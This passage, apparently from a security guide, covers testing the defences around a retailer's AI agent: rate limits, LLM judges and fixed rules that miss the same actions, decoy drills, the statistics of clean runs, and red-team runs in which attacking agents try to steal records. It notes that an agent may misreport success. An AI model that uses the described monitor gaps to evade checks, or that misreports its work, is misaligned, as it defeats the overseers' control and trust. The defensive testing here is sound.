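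The first row assumes an attacker who sends 500 tickets at once, each of which leaks one record in about 90 seconds. With the limit, an employee who responds in 16 minutes would be in time to prevent the harm the retailer has defined, though up to 160 records could leak before then. The limit would also delay honest customers, because the attacker's tickets would use up the allowance.

The limit on records, like the refund ledger, has to cover all sessions together. If the refund limit restarted at midnight, an attacker could take $10,000 just before midnight and $5,000 just after. The recovery period for deleted files protects them only if the agent's credential can't shorten it or empty the store that holds them.

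### What several layers miss together

The usual argument for combining defences is that an attack has to get past all of them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that if each layer misses a known share of attacks and the layers fail independently, the share that gets through every layer is the product of those shares.

In this example with invented figures, half of all thefts take one minute and half take nine, so the average is five. The thief copies a 15-minute token at a random moment. An automatic block takes effect four minutes after the first misuse, and a policy check misses 10% of the thefts. The token expires too late to stop 67% of thefts, and the block comes too late to stop 50%.

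| Calculation | Thefts that succeed |
|---|---|
| Multiply 67%, 50% and 10% | 3.3% |
| Allow for the fact that fast thefts often beat both expiry and the block | 4.7% |
| Also assume that 5% of thieves take over one server that runs all three defences | 9.4% |

The second row is higher because expiry and the block are both weak against fast thefts. A one-minute theft always finishes before the block takes effect, and it finishes before the credential expires 93% of the time. In the third row, the shared server matters more than the quality of any single defence. Halving the policy check's misses would reduce the 9.4% only to about 7.2%, while running the defences on separate servers that don't fail together would bring it back to 4.7%.

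*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often real checks miss the same actions. The test used 1,119 agent actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. One check was a set of 174 fixed text-matching rules, and four others were language models acting as judges. The rules missed 13.4% of the actions that should have been blocked, and one judge missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same action 1.4% of the time, close to the 1.3% measured. For two judges that each missed 10.5%, the same calculation predicts 1.1%, but both missed 5.2%.

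Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers. If two checks each miss a share p and together miss a share q, that number is ln q / ln p. For the two judges, ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 is about 1.3, so the second judge added about a third of what an independent one would have. Judges from different companies did little better. Pairing a judge with fixed rules should therefore come before adding a second judge.

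Improving one check doesn't always improve the combination either. Adding rules about cloud systems reduced the rule set's own misses by about a fifth, but the combinations of three judges already stopped every extra action the new rules caught. The retailer should therefore measure how many attacks get past all its defences together, as well as testing each one.

The near-perfect 1.3% doesn't prove that rules and judges fail independently. Yang tried to establish independence statistically and couldn't, and no attacker in the test adapted to the checks. The rules missed 52.9% of a set of cloud-related actions they weren't written for. An attacker who knows the rules could evade them at least that often by choosing actions that none of them match.

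How a test counts referrals to a person can also change the result. One judge missed 1.4% of the actions when referrals counted as catches and 9.8% when they counted as misses. A referral protects the retailer only if the action waits until the person decides, so the test should count a miss if the refund goes through while the manager is still reading about it.

### A drill for the whole defence

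The retailer can check most of these assumptions with a drill. It should run the drill on the real system with invented customers and orders, because a test copy may have different caches and logging delays. A scripted client is best for this, since it makes exactly the requests that the test needs:

| Step | Correct result | What to look for in the service's log |
|---|---|---|
| Use a token while it is valid, then replay it after it expires | The first request succeeds and the second fails | A refusal that gives expiry as the reason |
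| With a valid token, request a refund on another customer's order | The service refuses and no money moves | The decision and the rule or default that produced it |
| Touch a decoy, then repeat a permitted request every second | Requests succeed until the block and fail afterwards | An alert and a block for the same session |
| Process ordinary tickets throughout | All of them finish at normal speed | No refusals of honest requests |

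In the third step, the client needs a valid token that won't expire during the test. Otherwise the retailer might mistake an expired token for a successful block. Ghifiardi took the same precaution in the cloud test. The retailer should record the time from the touch to the first refusal, and repeat the step through each service the agent can reach. It should also send a forged alert and confirm that nobody loses access.

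The drill should include ordinary tickets because the other three steps test only a couple of kinds of permitted request, so a system could pass them and still refuse much of the retailer's legitimate work. Eurasia Review proposes a similar test for suppliers, which measures both the useful work they complete and the forbidden requests that the service refuses. It recommends checking the outcome in the service's own records, since an agent may misreport success or failure.

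If the response depends on an employee, the retailer should run some unannounced drills at night and at weekends. It should judge the response by these slower cases, because an attacker can choose when to start.

The script measures detection and response, but not how long a real agent takes to find a decoy, or whether it finds one at all. To test that, the retailer needs separate runs in which a language model tries to steal the test records. The retailer can then estimate the total time to containment by adding the time the model takes to touch a decoy to the delay measured in the scripted drill.

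### What twenty clean runs prove

Suppose the retailer runs 20 simulated thefts and none succeeds. The true success rate may still be well above zero. If each theft had a one in ten chance of succeeding, 20 independent runs would show no successes about 12% of the time.

The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, gives a simple upper limit when a test of n runs has no failures:

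upper limit = 3.84 / (n + 3.84)

The 3.84 comes from using 95% confidence. The limit is 16.1% after 20 clean runs, as in Ghifiardi's second study, and falls to 5% after 73, 3.7% after 100 and 1% after about 380. The same calculation applies to response times. If all 73 timed responses are shorter than the time to harm, the retailer can reasonably claim that no more than 5% of responses under the same conditions would be too slow.

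The runs have to differ in ways that could change the result. Replaying the same expired token at the same service 380 times is close to running one test, because the service makes the same comparison each time. The retailer would learn more from trying each service once, including those in other regions. Repeating a test is more useful when it involves a language model, whose choices vary from run to run, but the tickets and hidden instructions should vary too. Even 380 varied runs are weak evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who studies it and looks for a gap.

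### Whether the defence worked or the agent failed

A test with no thefts may show only that the attacking agent was incompetent. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, five attacking agents stole no records, even though the defence blocked none of them. The agents shared one computer and had time for only about five model turns each before the three-minute limit. In another test, a safety guard in the testing software, which was not part of the defence, blocked 19 of an agent's 40 calls.

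The retailer should first run the same attack without the defence, on an isolated copy of the system with invented data. If the agent can't steal the records there, its failure against the defended system doesn't show that the defence works. The copy should differ from the defended system only in the defence under test, and both runs should allow the same time and number of calls.

The log then has to show why each attempt ended. An error saying that an address doesn't exist usually means the agent made a mistake, whereas a refusal that names the blocked session suggests that the defence stopped it. In Ghifiardi's cloud test, the honeypot's alert and the gateway's block carried the same event number, so the log linked contact with the honeypot to the loss of access. A run that ends because the model declines to attack is evidence about that model's training. GitGuardian's test agent, for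 example, found eight credentials and wouldn't use them, but an attacker could switch to a model that would.

| How the attempt ended | What it says about the defence |
|---|---|
| The undefended attack succeeds, and the defended one ends in a logged refusal before any harm | The defence worked in this run |
| The service refuses a request, but only after the records have left | The response worked too late |
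| The agent uses a wrong address or runs out of time | Nothing, unless the defence caused the delay |
| The model declines to continue | Nothing about how the defence would handle a willing model |
| The agent steals the records | The defence failed |

Runs that end because the model makes a mistake or refuses shouldn't count towards the 73 or 380 clean runs. If only 8 of 20 attempts reached the defence and it stopped all 8, the upper limit is 32%, rather than the 16% from counting all 20. The retailer should still report the other 12, because leaving out difficult runs after seeing the result could make the defence look better than it is.

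If the slowest valid run takes seven minutes to contain and a theft takes five, the retailer has to shorten the response by more than two minutes or slow the theft. Lowering the limit on records per minute may well be easier, and the retailer can test that change by repeating the drill.
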